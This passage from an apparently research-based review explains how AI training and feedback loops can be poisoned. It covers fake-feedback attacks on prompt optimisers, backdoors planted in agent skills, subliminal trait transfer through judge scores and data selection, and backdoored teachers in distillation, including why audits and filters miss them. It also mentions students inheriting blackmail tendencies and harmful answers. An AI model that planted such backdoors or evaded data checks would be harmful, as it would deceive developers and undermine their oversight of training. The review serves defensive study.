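A drop in the real score is another possible warning sign, but it would be hard to rely on. Zhao and colleagues note that average helpfulness was slightly lower under the fake-feedback attack, at 0.57 instead of 0.61. When the metric was correctness, fake feedback lowered the average only from 0.55 to 0.54, although the attack success rate reached 56%, the highest in the study.

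### Damage from an honest score

With harmful queries and unaltered helpfulness scores, even the worst of the 50 prompts was safer than the starting prompt. Using the worst prompt makes such a result harder to get, so this is fairly strong evidence that safety improved in that run. After seeing the first batch, the optimiser had told the worker to put safety first.

Changing only the metric, from helpfulness to correctness, reversed the outcome. The attack success rate rose by 18 points, even though the correctness score came from the same reward model and had not been falsified. A different reward model, which the researchers chose because it separates helpfulness from safety more strictly, gave a rise of 16 points. They conclude that the first helpfulness score had implicitly included safety. A critic that rates only correctness gives the optimiser a reason to discourage refusals, because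 a refusal doesn't answer the question.

A developer who finds a damaged prompt therefore can't assume that somebody tampered with the scores. Besides the loop with the inverted tax label, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes another that went wrong without an attacker. Its optimiser replaced a code judge's entire rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. These 3s happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's real ones, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop adopted the broken prompt. Wahi cites another prompt change that raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying a judge's preferred vocabulary, but didn't make the system more precise at finding defects.

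To tell an attack from a badly chosen metric, an investigator would need the original queries and scores, and a way to confirm which critic produced each score. In the correctness run, the queries, the scores and their sources would all be genuine. The fake-feedback attack would leave evidence in the queries, but Zhao and colleagues point out that, for privacy reasons, companies may not look at individual customers' queries.

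They also suggest running several independent metrics and flagging large disagreements, but did not test this. It would probably expose a harmfulness score presented as helpfulness, because a real helpfulness score should move differently. However, genuine scores for helpfulness and correctness had opposite effects on safety in this study, so they might also disagree when there is no attack. A disagreement would therefore be a reason to investigate, but not proof of tampering. The method would be less suited to detecting fake feedback in queries, because the metrics there are all genuine and could disagree only after the answers had changed.

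### What to expect from ordinary traffic

Most of the runs trained only on harmful requests, so the optimiser could affect its score mainly through how the worker handled refusals. Ordinary users rarely ask for anything a model should refuse. If 1% of queries were harmful, 50 batches of ten would contain about five harmful queries, and a correctness score would mostly reward better answers to the others. The 18-point rise therefore probably overstates the danger of using correctness on normal traffic. The safety gain from the helpfulness score may be just as unrepresentative, because the optimiser added its safety instructions in response to harmful requests.

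The run with 10% poisoned data was meant to be more realistic. Zhao and colleagues took the other 90% of the queries from WildGuardMix, a public dataset that they describe as mostly benign. But Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built it to train and test safety classifiers, and their paper, *WildGuard*, reports that slightly more than half of its training prompts are harmful. Unless Zhao and colleagues selected the benign ones, the optimiser still saw far more harmful requests than a typical company would.

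This run also lacks a direct comparison, because the researchers did not run the mixed data without fake feedback. They compared its 10-point rise with the 2-point fall in the run with only HarmBench queries, so some of the rise could come from the different queries. Still, the result suggests that an attacker does not need to control most of the data, since a batch contained only one poisoned query on average.

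### Skills that agents write for themselves

Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can also improve by writing instructions for their own later use, which developers call skills. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in these skills by supplying some of the practice tasks. As in prompt optimisation, no weights changed.

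With 20 poisoned tasks, the agents carried out an extra action of the attacker's choice in 79.6% of later tasks that contained the trigger. This is an average over three sets of tasks and four systems for writing skills, all using the model Kimi-K2.5. Accuracy on tasks without the trigger was only 1.1 percentage points lower than after clean practice. In this version of the attack, the reference answers to the poisoned tasks were correct, so checking the answer key would not have exposed the poisoning.

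A harder version did falsify the reference answers, to make the agent answer wrongly when the trigger appeared. In one of the four systems, on questions about tables, the trigger turned wrong 80.0% of the answers that Kimi-K2.5 otherwise got right, and 54.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lin and colleagues found that the malicious rule in the skills looked like a legitimate step in solving the task, so a developer who read them could easily miss it.

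## Hidden preferences that pass through a judge's labels and scores

The attacks described so far left evidence that an investigator could find, such as a trigger word, a brand name or a false score. Some traits can also pass between models through data that show no visible trace of them, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, when a model trained on number sequences written by another model acquired that model's preference for owls. Two research teams have since tested whether a judge can pass on a trait to a student trained only on its own outputs and the judge's verdicts on them. It can, at least when the judge and student are copies of the same small model, but the measured changes are slight when the judge gives ordinary scores.

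### Preference labels on a student's own numbers

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, one as the student and one as the judge. For each prompt, the student wrote five continuations of a short list of numbers. They told the judge in its system prompt that it loved a particular animal (the cat, lion or panda).

The judge did not write an opinion of the numbers. The researchers measured how probable each continuation c was for the judge under the animal prompt and again under a neutral prompt, and took the difference:

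score(c) = log P(c | animal prompt) − log P(c | neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. The subtraction matters because a model's probability for a list of numbers depends mostly on how ordinary the list looks. That influence is nearly the same under both prompts, so it cancels and leaves only what the animal prompt changed. In a similar design, Kim and Choi found that the part all judges share makes up 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect on the scores.

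The student then trained on up to 30,000 of these pairs with DPO. The researchers measured its preference by asking it, in 50 differently worded questions, to pick a favourite from five animals. They compared it with a control student, whose pairs came from a judge with only the neutral prompt, and with a student trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels should push the student away from the animal if the labels carry the preference, but should not reliably reverse the effect if training on numbers merely disturbs the student's preferences.

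The table shows how much each student's preference for the judge's animal changed relative to the control. The paper's tables give no unit, but the figures are probably percentage points of probability.

| Judge's animal | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Gap between them | Gap after a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
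| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

For cats and lions, both the normal and the swapped labels moved the student in the expected direction. For pandas, the labels had almost no effect. The student trained on normal labels favoured pandas more than the student trained on swapped labels on 52% of the questions, which is close to chance. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the judge's preference for pandas was weaker to begin with. They picked all three animals because the judge already showed some preference for them, so the effect might be weaker for a random animal.

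They also checked whether a judge that preferred cats moved the student's preference for cats more than its preference for the other animals. It did so reliably only after they replaced the student's original prompt in the judge's input with the words "Produce numbers". Even then, they describe consistency across animals as a challenge.

In a like-for-like comparison with Cloud and colleagues' method, which uses text written by the biased model, the paper's labels had a larger effect only for lions (+9.51 against +1.40). Their effect was slightly smaller for cats (+5.47 against +6.52) and much smaller for pandas (+0.29 against +4.64). The paper reports a larger effect for cats too because it compares the whole gap between normal and swapped labels with the text method's one-way change from the control.

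In the second round, the trained students wrote new numbers, the same judge labelled them, and the students trained again. According to the abstract, the transmitted traits strengthen over repeated rounds. When the students learned by imitating the chosen answers, the gap did grow for all three animals, from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions, but under DPO it shrank for all three. The training method therefore seems to affect whether repetition strengthens a hidden preference.

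Picking the best and worst of five continuations has 20 possible outcomes, so the judge's choice can carry about 4.3 bits, more than the one bit per sample that the paper attributes to the channel. The student also trains on only the two most extreme continuations for each prompt, which makes a faint signal easier to learn.

Most developers' judges write a verdict rather than supply probabilities for this kind of subtraction. In a preliminary test closer to that practice, the researchers showed the judge two number sequences and asked which better reflected its "inner preferences". When the judge's preference came only from a prompt, the student trained on normal labels favoured the judge's animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues interpret this as robustness against the attack. But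 if the labels had no effect, the figure should be near 50%, and 0% means that the student with swapped labels consistently favoured the animal more. When the judge's preference came from fine-tuning, the figures were 84% for lions, 62% for pandas and 2% for cats. The evidence that written verdicts can pass on a chosen preference is therefore weak.

### A bias hidden in the choice of pairs

A critic that decides which preference pairs enter a training set can pass on a trait without writing or changing any of them. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, call their method logit-linear selection. It starts with an existing preference dataset and a system prompt s that describes a trait. A selector model then gives each pair a score:

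w = [log P(y⁺|x, s) − log P(y⁻|x, s)] − [log P(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)]

As before, x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The score w measures how much the system prompt raises the selector's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer is twice as probable as the rejected one without the system prompt, and 2.2 times as probable when the selector is told in the system prompt that it loves owls. Then w is log(2.2/2), or about 0.1. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains the student on them with DPO, without the system prompt.

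This can work because the log-probability a language model gives an answer under a system prompt is approximately the dot product of two lists of numbers, one describing the system prompt and the other the question and answer. Each list needs only about 10,000 numbers, although the possible prompts and answers are practically unlimited. A system prompt about owls therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and most preference pairs point slightly towards or away from it, even if they have nothing to do with owls.

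Selecting the pairs that point in the owl direction lets these tiny contributions add up. If each pair contributes 0.02 in that direction, plus random variation of about 1, then 10,000 pairs contribute 200 in total, while the random variation grows only to about 100. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader who checks the pairs one by one may find nothing. Syla and Li (2026) draw the same lesson for dataset audits in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes on a lecture about the method.

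The lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes the experiments. The team scored the public dataset Tulu 2.5 with a 7B selector, kept the top tenth of the pairs and removed examples directly related to the trait. For a love of an animal, they removed every example that mentioned it. For a habit of answering in another language, they kept only English examples. Another prompt described an evil ruler who wanted to subordinate humanity. After training, a model with a hidden liking for elephants compared a surprise bill to an elephant in the bushes in its advice on personal budgeting.

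Aden-Ali and colleagues report that the selected pairs also affect models from families other than the selector's. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) supports this with data selected for sycophancy or misalignment. In every student model tested, pairs selected for a trait increased that trait more than a random subset did, even though selection and training used only the first 20 tokens of each answer.

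This evidence is broader than the evidence from number sequences, but it does not come from a student's own outputs. The answers are ordinary prose by other writers, so some of the effect could come from hints that the filters missed. Hints of a domineering character are harder to remove completely than mentions of elephants. Whether the filters missed some hints may not matter much for security. Someone who can choose a tenth of a dataset could plant a trait without changing any labels, so a check for false labels would find nothing.

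### Ordinary scores in reinforcement learning

Both methods isolate the trait by subtracting what the judge or selector would have done without it. Kim and Choi asked whether a trait also gets through when GRPO uses one judge's score with nothing subtracted. Their students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 0.34. A rule gave the lowest reward in the group to any list that broke the format or named an animal under test.

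In the main experiments, the judge was a copy of the student's starting model. Either a system prompt or fine-tuning on 400 examples gave it a preference for an animal. Each list's reward was its log-probability under the judge. The paper calls this a language-model judge, but nobody asked the model to rate anything. Some training methods use such rewards. However, a score out of ten carries much less detail, and the preliminary test by Magistrali and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the signal would survive in it.

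A student's preferences among animals also drift during training for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but different judges. One judge might prefer sloths and the other lemurs. For each student they measured a preference margin B, the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 questions about favourite animals. They defined transfer as

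S = ½ · [ (change in B under the sloth judge) − (change in B under the lemur judge) ]

A positive S means the two students moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences. In one set of eight pairs, B fell by 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge, so S was +0.09. Both students moved towards lemurs, but the one with the sloth judge moved less. A developer who compared that student only with its starting model would have concluded that training had reduced its preference for sloths.

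### How a score for a list moves a preference

To first order, one GRPO step moves the student's weights by

η · Σ A(c) · ∇log π(c)

where η is the learning rate, A(c) is the advantage of answer c (its standardised score within its group), and ∇log π(c) is the direction in weight space that makes c more probable. The step changes the preference margin by

change in B ≈ η · Σ A(c) · k(c), with k(c) = ∇B · ∇log π(c)

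The number k(c) measures how much the preference for sloths rises when training makes answer c more probable. It can be nonzero even when c is a list of numbers, because the same weights produce both the lists and the animal names.

At the first step, the two students in a pair have the same weights and therefore the same k. Subtracting one student's change from the other's, and averaging over the answers they happen to sample, gives

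S ≈ η · Σ d(c) · k(c), with d(c) = ½ · [A_sloth(c) − A_lemur(c)]

Advantages average zero within each group, so d does too, and the sum equals the number of answers times the covariance of d and k. A trait reaches the student if the lists that the sloth judge scores relatively highly also happen to pull this particular student towards sloths.

The following group of four answers is an invented illustration. The scores are log-probabilities, and the advantages come from the usual GRPO formula.

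| Answer | Score, sloth judge | Score, lemur judge | Advantage, sloth judge | Advantage, lemur judge | d | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −32.5 | −33.5 | +1.49 | +1.29 | +0.10 | +1 |
| 2 | −39.5 | −38.5 | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.10 | −2 |
| 3 | −41.5 | −40.5 | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −1 |
| 4 | −46.5 | −47.5 | −1.29 | −1.49 | +0.10 | +2 |

The judges agree almost completely, and their difference accounts for only 1% of the variance in either one's scores. Multiplying each advantage by k and summing gives −1.00 for the sloth judge's student and −2.19 for the lemur judge's, in units of the learning rate. Both students move towards lemurs, mainly because answer 4 pulls towards sloths and both judges score it badly. But the sloth judge's student moves less far, so the judge has passed on some of its preference. Half the difference between the students is +0.60, which equals the sum of d times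 k.

Suppose the same judges score the same answers from a student whose values of k are +2, +1, −1 and −2. Both sums are +5.97 and the transfer is exactly zero. The judges' bias is unchanged, but its effects on this student cancel out because the two answers that the sloth judge scores relatively highly pull the student equally hard in opposite directions, and so do the other two.

The formula describes only the first step, because the two students then write different lists and their values of k change. It also leaves out the optimiser, which rescales each step. When Kim and Choi repeated the calculation at saved points during training, using the actual weight changes, it gave the right direction for the change in S in 59 of 60 intervals.

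### Where the chain can break

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages. First, the judge's trait must show up in its scores (emission). Second, the score differences must favour answers that move this student (absorption). They measure absorption as the correlation between d and k. Third, the effect must build up over 80 training steps (transfer). Finally, it must reach the student's answers (behaviour).

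The judges' scores almost always reflected their preferences. The study tested all 48 combinations of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two combinations because the untrained student wrote too few valid lists. In 45 of the other 46, scores differed clearly more between judges that preferred different animals than between judges that preferred the same animal.

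The scores reflected superficial features. Judges of invented words favoured words that shared letters with the animal's name. Judges of numbers tended to favour larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal, but these preferences did not match the animals' real sizes.

These judges may not have passed on a preference. When a system prompt said that the judge hated the animal, its bias towards particular lists stayed largely the same. The researchers retrained six cells with new wording. The student moved towards the named animal in five of them when the prompt said the judge loved it, in three when it said the judge hated it, and in two when it said the judge had only read about it. In one cell, the estimated transfer was larger with hate (+0.053) than with love (+0.038). Much of the signal seems to come simply from the animal's name appearing in the judge's context.

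The reverse also occurred. Some judges learned their preference from comparisons that named both animals, and they applied it correctly to new comparisons. But their scores showed the preference much less, and the students did not acquire it in the three cells tested. Asking a judge about its preferences is therefore a poor way to predict which ones its students will acquire.

Absorption only partly explains why transfer appeared in some cells and not others. Across 35 cells, the average absorption over eight versions of the judge had a correlation of 0.49 with transfer. The direction of transfer can depend on the random seed used to fine-tune the judge. Among judges trained the same way to prefer elephants or tigers, one version with an absorption of +0.42 gave a transfer of +0.09, and another with −0.41 gave −0.09. This suggests that a person who gives a judge a preference does not control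 which way the student will move.

### How large the effect is

Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 of the 48 cells at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in 20 such findings is expected to be false. An eighteenth cell narrowly missed the threshold. In all 18, the shift was in the judge's direction. Six of the 18 used lists of numbers, which cannot contain letters from an animal's name.

One of the word-list cells contained some visible clues. Early in training, 13% to 18% of the Qwen student's lists included words such as "squishy" and "gooey", and the judge that preferred slugs rewarded them. The other 17 results held up when the researchers excluded this cell.

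The average transfer in the 18 cells was 0.035, which means that the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed between the paired students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student gave the two names equal probability, the other would favour its judge's animal by about 51.7% to 48.3%. The largest cell average, 0.082, corresponds to a factor of only 1.18.

Changes this small rarely showed up in anything a user would see. The researchers sampled answers in 12 cells and found a shift in the chosen animal in two of them, by 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither shift was significant after they corrected for testing 12 cells. For animals, the study therefore provides evidence of changed probabilities inside the model, but not of changed conversations.

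To check that the judge's preference caused the transfer, Kim and Choi scored every answer with both judges during training and split the score into a shared part and a difference. When they removed only the difference, the transfer disappeared in both cells they tested, though the students still moved about as far from their starting point. S fell from +0.089 to +0.004 in one cell, and in the other from +0.073 to −0.034, which was not distinguishable from zero.

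This result is reassuring about the measurement, but it was almost certain to occur, because without the difference both students in a pair receive the same reward. Doubling the difference was a more demanding test of the theory, and its results were unclear. Transfer rose in one cell and fell in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

### Judges from other models

The invented example suggests that a judge built on a different model might have the same bias and still fail to pass it on. Kim and Choi tested this by swapping the judges, so that Qwen scored the Llama student and Llama scored the Qwen student. They also tried 8B judges from both families.

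These judges showed the trait in their scores about as strongly as before, but on different lists. The correlation between their score differences and those of the student's own model never exceeded 0.12. No cell met the standard for established transfer under a judge from the other family. None of the 16 combinations with 8B judges met it either, including those where the judge came from the student's own family.

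The comparisons with the other family may have missed some transfer, because they used eight pairs of students per cell, while every established result with the student's own model used at least 16. Stronger evidence comes from pooling all 46 cells, where a same-model judge had a clearly larger effect than a judge from the other family.

The Llama judge was smaller than the Qwen student, so this was also a small test of whether a weaker critic can steer a stronger model subliminally. The judge did not do so in any condition. A weak judge can reward a visible feature such as a brand name, but the subliminal route seems to need an accidental match between the judge's scores and the student's weights, which is most likely when the two are the same model. This is the case in loops that use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, as *What Is Missing* does. Using a judge from another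 model family would probably weaken the subliminal route.

In the logit-linear selection results, by contrast, the trait did cross between families. The type of data may explain the difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which natural language carried hidden influence to other models more readily than numbers did. Kim and Choi found a similar pattern. The scores of judges from different families overlapped only because all the judges favoured the letters of the animals' names in the invented words, and there was no such overlap for numbers. Ordinary prose has far more features that different models interpret alike, so a developer cannot assume that switching to a judge from another family would protect the model when the answers are normal text.

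### Judges that like rude or harsh answers

A liking for sloths is harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with dispositions that a developer would not want. They now told the judge that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the paired judge that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment had 12 cells, each with 40 pairs of students.

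At the end of training, the researchers established an effect on the students' preferences in six cells, towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two. The clearest case was a Qwen student writing invented words for a judge that liked harshness. The student's description of its own manner moved towards "harsh" relative to its pair, by 0.95 standard deviations of the variation between pairs. This shows that the effect was consistent, but not that it was large.

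The researchers then inferred how the student would answer questions about its own style by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. These inferred choices shifted toward the judge's preference in three cells, all with the Qwen student, by at most about one percentage point. In two other cells they shifted away from it by nearly as much.

The paper calls this a safety risk in standard GRPO. It shows that a disposition can influence a student through scores on text that never mentions the disposition. But the students' answers were about themselves. A model that is slightly more likely to describe its style as harsh may not be any harsher to users, and the experiment did not measure that. The students were also far smaller than the models companies deploy and trained for only 80 steps, so it is unknown whether the effect would grow with larger models or longer training.

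### Why common safeguards miss the signal

A developer who compares a judge's average scores with a trusted judge's would mostly see what all judges have in common. Kim and Choi measured this common component as roughly 10 to 100 times as large as the part that carries the trait. But GRPO rewards each answer relative to the others in its group, so a bias missed in the averages can still affect training by slightly changing how those answers compare.

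Kim and Choi found no statistically significant change in transfer when they replaced the eight scores in each group with ranks, expressed as fixed values from −3.5 to +3.5. Transfer was +0.060 with ranks and +0.073 with scores in one cell, and +0.095 and +0.089 in another. Ranks prevent a judge from exaggerating small differences, and they would have removed the signal in the invented group above, because both judges put the four answers in the same order. But in real groups, some answers have nearly equal scores, and even a slight bias can reverse their order.

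Penalizing movement away from the starting model also protects less than one might expect, because a trait this small requires little movement. In one cell, the researchers subtracted the starting model's log-probability from the reward. The student then moved only about a sixth as far from its starting point, but S was still +0.043, about half its usual value.

Feng and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can increase the transfer of a hidden preference. They used logit-linear selection to give a 1B model a hidden liking for owls, and varied β, the strength of the penalty in DPO. With pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the model barely acquired the trait at β = 0.02, and acquired it more strongly at 0.16 than at 0.04. Wherever the trait transferred, it was also stronger when they trained a small set of added weights than when they trained the entire model, although training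 only the added weights is meant to limit how much the model changes.

They argue that a simple preference requires only a simple change to the model. When training restricts how much the student can change, it can't memorise individual examples, so a simple shift that fits many of them slightly better becomes more likely. For each setting, they reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the results show what can happen under favourable conditions, not what a typical developer would see.

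Pathmanathan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the earlier trigger attacks on DPO, where a weaker penalty made the model easier to poison. A developer who raises β to resist a trigger could therefore make the model more vulnerable to a hidden preference, and no single setting is safe against both.

### Checking a judge before training

Kim and Choi propose testing the judge and student together before training. The student's starting version writes several answers to each prompt in a set. The judge scores them twice, first with a prompt that states a disposition, such as harshness, and then with one that states its opposite. If the scores differ more between opposite dispositions than between different wordings of the same disposition, the disposition affects the judge's scores.

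The developer next tests whether training on those scores could make this student prefer harshness. The developer shifts the student's weights very slightly in the direction that makes it prefer harshness, and measures which answers become more probable. If the harsh judge also scores these answers relatively highly, the first training steps should push the student towards harshness. The developer also checks how close the student already is to giving a different answer, since a small push can't change its choice when it strongly favors one answer.

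For the 12 cells with dispositions, this predicted the start of training fairly well. The three cells with the weakest match between judge and student showed no transfer at any point. In the other nine, the student's preference initially moved in the predicted direction, though it later reversed in two of them.

The animal experiments show that the check can fail in both directions. The cell with the strongest positive match, at +0.42, produced no detectable transfer after 16 pairs of runs. In another cell, the judge's initial scores barely showed the trait and the match was slightly negative, but the student still moved in the judge's direction. Kim and Choi say their account does not predict the outcome of an individual run. A good result on the check therefore does not show that the judge is safe, though a bad result is still a reason to change the judge.

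If the check flags a judge, the suggested fix is to replace it with a version fine-tuned from a different random seed, or to reword its system prompt. In one cell of the experiment where the student had moved against the judge's preference, two other wordings of the same preference removed the effect.

The check also depends on the developer naming the right trait, because they write it into the judge's prompt. It can show whether that trait could pass from this judge to this student, but not which trait an attacker has hidden in the judge's weights. It would miss a loyalty or political preference that nobody thought to include.

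## Distillation from a compromised model

A critic has more influence when its words become training text. In distillation with the critic as teacher, a developer may train a model on answers the critic revised, on example answers it wrote, or on its critiques, for instance to build a smaller critic. Most experiments on hidden traits in training text have used teachers that write answers, reword sentences or continue lists of numbers. These experiments show that a teacher's preference can pass to a student through text that filters classify as harmless, sometimes even if the student is from another model family. Applying these results to critiques requires further assumptions.

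### Preferences in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues posted the original subliminal learning experiment in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, that it had a favourite animal, such as the owl, or a favourite tree, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They trained a student, another copy of the same model, on those lists. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

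The researchers had removed any output that referred to the trait. In another version, they used a misaligned model as the teacher and also removed numbers with negative associations. The student still learned to give harmful answers. Traits also passed through code, but mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

The first-order formula for GRPO helps explain why the match between models matters. When a student imitates text instead of earning rewards, every advantage equals one, and a training step changes its preference margin by

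change in B ≈ η · Σ k(c)

Here c runs over the teacher's texts, η is the learning rate, and k(c) again measures how much the preference for owls rises when training makes text c more probable. For text sampled from the student, k averages zero. A teacher that prefers owls writes some lists slightly more often than the student would and others less often, so the average over its lists can differ from zero, and the small effects of thousands of lists add up. But k depends on the student's weights, so the same lists may have no consistent effect on another model.

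Hadley and Gultepe (2026) give a similar explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They argue that accidental connections in the teacher's weights link owls to certain numbers, and that a student can learn the preference from the numbers only if it shares those connections. They also cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with small networks that classify handwritten digits. It showed that a student can learn from meaningless outputs if it starts with the same weights as its teacher.

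### Reworded sentences

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a critic's revisions. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, that it loved a particular animal, and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. One judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. A second judge checked samples from the dolphin and eagle data and rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases on other subjects that the first had accepted.

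The researchers trained a student, also GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the reworded sentences. The preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than in a student whose teacher had no favourite animal, and the preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The difference was under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls.

Gisler and colleagues then gave the teacher sentences that insulted its favourite animal. The student still acquired the preference, with gains of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. So a developer cannot rely on a text's stated opinion to predict which preference a student will learn from it. The researchers did not have people check whether the meaning had stayed the same, or test a student from another model family.

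### Ordinary answers and other model families

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that a hidden preference can cross between model families when the training text is ordinary answers. The teacher models, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4.1, answered instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples. Each teacher had a hidden liking for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and was also told to be brief.

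The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target. GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment towards the target, and they discarded the answer if any rating was above zero. The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training, the student named the target as its favourite much more often in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. One exception was when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and the target was Stalin, perhaps because GPT-4.1 refused the role of a Stalin admirer.

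Text written by Gemma-3 also affected three newer or unrelated students, to different degrees. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan 74% and Catholicism 40%, and Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% and Catholicism 38%. Students trained on clean text never named either. Gemma-4, the student most closely related to the teacher, was not the most affected, which suggests that the effect does not depend on shared weights.

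Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, although one was a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Two defences looked for unusually frequent words, two used a language-model judge, and one had GPT-5.1-mini reword every answer. Four more looked for outliers in numerical representations of the text, and the last was a classifier trained on examples of the poison. Some defences used information that a defender would not realistically have. One version of the judge, for example, was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked.

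The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on Gemma-3's text.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Fully informed judge | All answers reworded | Classifier trained on poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The paper calls the reductions from the informed judge and from rewording marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of rewording. On average across GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and all four targets, the judge lowered the rate from 58% to 51%, and rewording lowered it to 36%. Despite its access to the poison, the classifier was right only about 30% of the time when choosing among five categories, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

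The word-frequency and judge filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about as many as they wrongly flagged in clean data. The same filters caught all the examples in an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. Draganov and colleagues therefore recommend checking the trained model as well as the data. Narrow finetuning leaves traces in a model's activations that such checks could look for, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

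The poisoned text may have contained readable hints of the preference. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that found subtle traces in the data, which people and language-model judges could often identify by reading it. One answer in the pro-British data listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party. The informed judge removed that answer, and the reworded version said "trash bags". Many weaker hints, each too slight to justify removing an answer, could together make the text recognisably British. This would explain why the preference passed between model families, because different models learn the same associations from human writing.

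A critic from another model family therefore does not guarantee safety when the training text is ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between families when the training text was lists of numbers.

Traits can also spread this way without an attacker. Google DeepMind's informal report *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 10,000 prompts. Flash inherited tendencies to doubt that the year was 2026 and to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Training on other models' answers to the same prompts produced neither tendency. The team counts the transfer as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause, because the two Gemini models started from different weights.

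Deleting suspicious examples did little to stop the transfer. For each habit, the team found a particular set of prompts, 5% to 10% of the total, where using another model's answers removed the habit but deleting the prompts did not. The team suspects that related behaviour in the remaining answers was enough to pass the habit on. A developer who discovers that a critic is compromised may therefore need to replace its text with another model's instead of only deleting the worst parts.

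### Backdoors and learned skills

Backdoors are harder to pass on because the trigger rarely appears in the student's training data. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary instruction dataset to distill six backdoored models into clean copies of Llama 2. The teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of triggered requests, while none of the students exceeded 6%. One teacher, which Rando and Tramèr had released after their work on poisoned human feedback, had a rate of 93.3%, compared with 2.0% for its student.

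De Muri and colleagues then built backdoors to survive distillation. In the student model, these backdoors worked on up to about 60% of requests containing the trigger. The attacker had to anticipate roughly what data the developer would use, but often did not need to know the exact dataset.

In these tests the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared this with learning from written answers. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written answers refused at most 3% of triggered requests, even with a trigger of the kind designed to survive distillation. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for similar text refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered requests.

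As a hypothetical example, suppose part of a trigger raises the probability that an answer begins with a refusal from 0.01% to 0.5%. The refusal would appear in about one in 200 written answers, and a filter could remove it. But a student trained on the teacher's probabilities would be exposed to the change in every case, so a backdoor can affect the student even when the text looks normal.

Knowledge passed through text more easily than backdoors did. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on the practice questions for ARC-Challenge, a science test, and had it write lists of numbers. Training on these lists raised a student's test score from 50.0% to 56.3%. A student whose teacher had not trained on the practice questions scored 47.4%. The researchers suggest that learning a subject changes all of a model's output, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger appears.

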